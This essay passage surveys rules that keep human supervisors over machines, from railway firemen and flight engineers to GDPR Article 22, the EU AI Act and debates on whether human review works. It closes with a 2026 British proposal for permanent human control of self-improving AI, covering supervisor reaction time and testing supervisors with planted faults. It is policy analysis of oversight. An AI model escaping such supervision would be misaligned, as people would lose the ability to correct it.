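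The arbitrators thought freight trains did not need a fireman because a brakeman usually rode in the cab too. *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 177* (1970) also quotes their finding that no evidence supported the charge that firemen did no useful work. The value of an extra supervisor depends on what the others miss. If a driver notices 90% of hazards and a brakeman notices 60% of the remainder, only 4% of the hazards are left for a fireman to catch.

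By 1970 the railways had cut 18,000 firemen's jobs, and the union wanted many of them back. The union presented statistics linking a rise in accidents to the cuts, and the railways used their own statistics to argue that there was little or no connection. The railways estimated that restoring all 18,000 jobs would cost $233 million a year, on top of the $179 million they were paying for about 20,000 firemen. That is about $12,900 per restored job, compared with about $9,000 per existing fireman, so the estimate may have been high.

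Emergency Board No. 177 found the new safety evidence too weak to overturn earlier findings. It recommended that the railways stop hiring firemen and let the job disappear as the existing firemen left. A 1969 merger of four unions had made this easier by putting firemen and brakemen in the same union, which could agree to combine their jobs.

About 5,000 firemen's jobs remained in 1985, when another presidential board recommended ending them by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The railways had finished switching from steam to diesel 26 years earlier. The number of jobs had fallen from 20,000 to 5,000 at about 9% a year, much the same rate as for New York's lift attendants in the 1950s. But many lift owners still had to buy new machinery before they could dismiss anybody. The railways already had their diesels, so without the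 agreements they could have dropped the firemen much sooner.

A similar dispute later arose over the second person in the cab. In July 2013 a parked oil train that had run with a single operator rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration, the American safety regulator, proposed requiring at least two crew members but acknowledged that it lacked reliable data comparing one-person and two-person crews. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 under a new president, and an appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021.

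The agency issued a final rule in April 2024, which took effect that June. Rail unions had campaigned for it, and railway companies challenged it in court. The rule delays the move to one-person crews but still allows it, because a railway can apply to run a train with one person if it submits a risk assessment.

### From three in the cockpit to two, and from two to one

Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and other systems. Around 1980 manufacturers were developing jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767, whose computers could do most of this work. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, wanted a third person in the cockpit and threatened that its members would stop flying. President Reagan appointed a task force, which concluded in July 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that a third was not justified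 on safety grounds. The union accepted the findings.

The task force could draw on experience with two-pilot crews, because smaller jets such as the DC-9 had carried passengers with two pilots since 1965, alongside jets with three people in the cockpit. Regulators have no comparable record for airliners with one pilot at the controls.

In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study on letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. Manufacturers were interested in the idea, and pilots' unions opposed it. The agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that this was as safe as having two pilots on duty. It was concerned about the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the resting pilot being groggy after waking, and the loss of cross-checking.

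A second pilot is a backup for the first as well as a check on the machine. If a pilot has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming incapacitated in any hour, this would happen about ten times in ten million hours of cruising with one pilot on duty. Each time, the aircraft would have to fly itself until the other pilot took over. An autopilot that makes fewer errors does not solve this problem unless it can also manage the flight alone for that long.

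### Metro drivers and dockworkers

Paris converted Line 1 of its metro, which opened in 1900, to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012, and later converted Line 4. The operator installed platform doors, ran driverless trains alongside trains with drivers during the changeover, and moved the drivers to other work. The mayor of London has rejected driverless trains because of their cost, and the drivers' union had promised to fight them.

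Unions may not have decided the outcome in both cities. London's deep lines run in narrow tunnels, which makes it harder to evacuate a train that has no staff. Paris also converted one line at a time, so it could offer drivers posts elsewhere on the network, which an operator converting every line at once could not do.

At American ports, union contracts restrict automation directly. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, and automation was the main issue left after the two sides agreed on pay. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated terminals and equipment but allows partial automation with job guarantees. The union's main argument is about employment, so evidence that automated cranes are safe would not settle the dispute.

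The ban on full automation still allows a supervisor in name only. At some terminals, cranes already stack containers by themselves while a remote operator handles truck loading. The operator's share of the work could shrink a great deal before the crane counted as fully automated. Job guarantees protect dockworkers better because they apply however little of the work remains.

### The same machine under different rules

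It is hard to tell how much these rules kept supervisors in place, because governments and unions write them in response to the same technology and costs that influence employers. Parliament stopped requiring a person to walk ahead of light vehicles only after cars had appeared. Airlines had ordered the new jets before the 1981 task force approved two-pilot crews for them. In both cases, the owners of the new machines had a reason to press for a change in the rule.

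Comparing operators that use the same machine under different agreements removes part of this problem.

| Machine | More people | Fewer people |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737, 1970s | United Airlines: three pilots | Southwest Airlines: two pilots |
| Boeing 767, 1980s | Ansett, in Australia: two pilots and a flight engineer | Other airlines: two pilots |
| Container-yard equipment | East and Gulf coast ports: no full automation | Some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach: automated vehicles and cranes |

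The aircraft at United and Ansett needed only two pilots, so union agreements or demands explain the extra person. The effect of labour agreements is harder to isolate at the ports. The West Coast dockworkers' union accepted automation in its 2008 contract, but Los Angeles and Long Beach are also the country's busiest container ports, so expensive equipment is more likely to pay for itself there.

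The 1963 railway award is better evidence, because the rule changed suddenly while the locomotives stayed the same. The railways then cut 18,000 jobs in about six years, so firemen had kept their jobs mainly because of the agreement. The agreement may still have made railways safer, since an employer who bears only part of the cost of accidents may cut more supervisors than it should.

### A right to a human decision

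Newer rules do more to protect people affected by automated decisions than workers replaced by machines. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents or another law authorises it. Even then, people generally keep the right to contest the result and to have a human intervene.

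Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies have a reason to employ a nominal supervisor. If a clerk's signature were enough, a lender could avoid the article by paying someone to approve every computer-generated refusal. European regulators therefore say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

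Britain inherited Article 22 and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. Where the looser rules apply, staff can review decisions after a complaint instead of checking each one before it is made. If 2% of 100,000 loan applicants asked for a review, the lender would need people to check 2,000 cases instead of 100,000.

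Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and policing, to be designed so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

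Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may still automate approvals. This fits the break-even rule, because the patient bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal, and the insurer has too little reason of its own to pay for a human check.

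The requirement would achieve little if doctors only signed what the computer suggested. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

### Does a duty to review make decisions safer?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people for tasks that research suggests they cannot do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. A government can then adopt a flawed system and point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of the officials who bought the system.

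Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, by showing that it suits the decision and producing evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

Gaube and colleagues agree with much of this. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. But they think organisations can design oversight better, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They also divide the work among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist would correct individual reports, a developer would check whether the system's accuracy was declining across many patients, and a compliance officer could demand that the developer retrain the system. Their framework is a plan, so it does not by itself refute Green's claim that reviewers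 fail in practice.

A stronger reply is that human review also lets people contest decisions. Someone who appeals can point out the mistake and supply facts that the computer never had. Appealed decisions are also more likely to be wrong than routine ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and 100 people appeal, including 30 of the 50 who received wrong decisions. A reviewer of every decision would find an error in 5% of cases, while a reviewer of appeals would find one in 30%. The 20 people who received wrong decisions but did not appeal would get no help, perhaps because they did not know they could appeal. This argument supports a right to appeal more than a duty to check every decision.

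The legal scholar Orly Lobel shares Green's doubts about reviewers but draws the opposite conclusion. Green would hold back an algorithm until somebody had justified its use, whereas Lobel argues that in some areas the law should encourage taking people out of the loop, because their oversight does more harm than good. Which approach is right in a given case depends partly on whether the algorithm alone does better than the old procedure, and a duty to have a reviewer does not require anyone to find that out.

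### When directors may drop the check

A company may also be free to withdraw its supervisors without any new law. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers an American company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes. Its directors have a duty to monitor whether the company obeys the law, which might at first require human specialists to check the updates. Once the software outperforms the specialists, Fagan argues, the directors could probably meet their duty without those checks, just as accountants aren't expected to check a calculator by hand. They would only have to make sure the software stayed better than people.

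The argument is a prediction about how courts would apply existing duties. Fagan cites Katja Langenbucher's contrary view that boards must keep some discretion to overrule an AI system to which they delegate decisions. American law also requires directors to be human. A company could therefore have human directors while nobody checked any individual tax return.

A specialist who makes more errors than the software can still be worth employing to check it, so directors who compared only the two error rates would drop the check too soon. Suppose the software gets one return in 100 wrong and a specialist working alone gets three in 100 wrong, but the specialist catches 40% of the software's errors. If each error costs $5,000, checking saves an average of $20 per return. The check is worthwhile if it costs less than that and the specialist does not introduce errors into correct returns.

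Directors also need evidence that the software is still better. Fagan suggests that something as simple as checking that the company has installed the latest update might be enough. But an update can introduce errors. It would be safer to have specialists check a random sample of returns, and the company could still stop checking most of them.

### Britain's proposal for permanent human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says his main concern was AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. He had discussed the risk with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 group of large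 economies in 2027.

Under the four-part proposal, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

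A person who can notice a problem and step in is on the loop, not in it. The standards would need to define how quickly that person must be able to act. If an AI system takes 1,000 actions a minute and its supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the system will take 10,000 more actions in that time. For some systems, control might require limits on what the AI can do before someone has looked at its work.

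A binding rule would also have to identify the systems it covers and the company responsible for each, which might be the developer or the business using the AI. To prevent supervision in name only, it could require companies to plant harmless faults and report how many their supervisors catch and how long the supervisors take to stop the system. It would need to give inspectors access to the records and penalize companies that fail. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so each government would have to write these requirements into its own law or sign a treaty.

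The word "always" makes it harder to revise the rule as machines and supervisors change. Governments could keep the principle permanent and review the detailed requirements every few years, but they would have to settle in advance what happens if a review ends in disagreement. Congress limited the 1963 railway award to two years, and the courts then had to decide which staffing rules applied after it expired.
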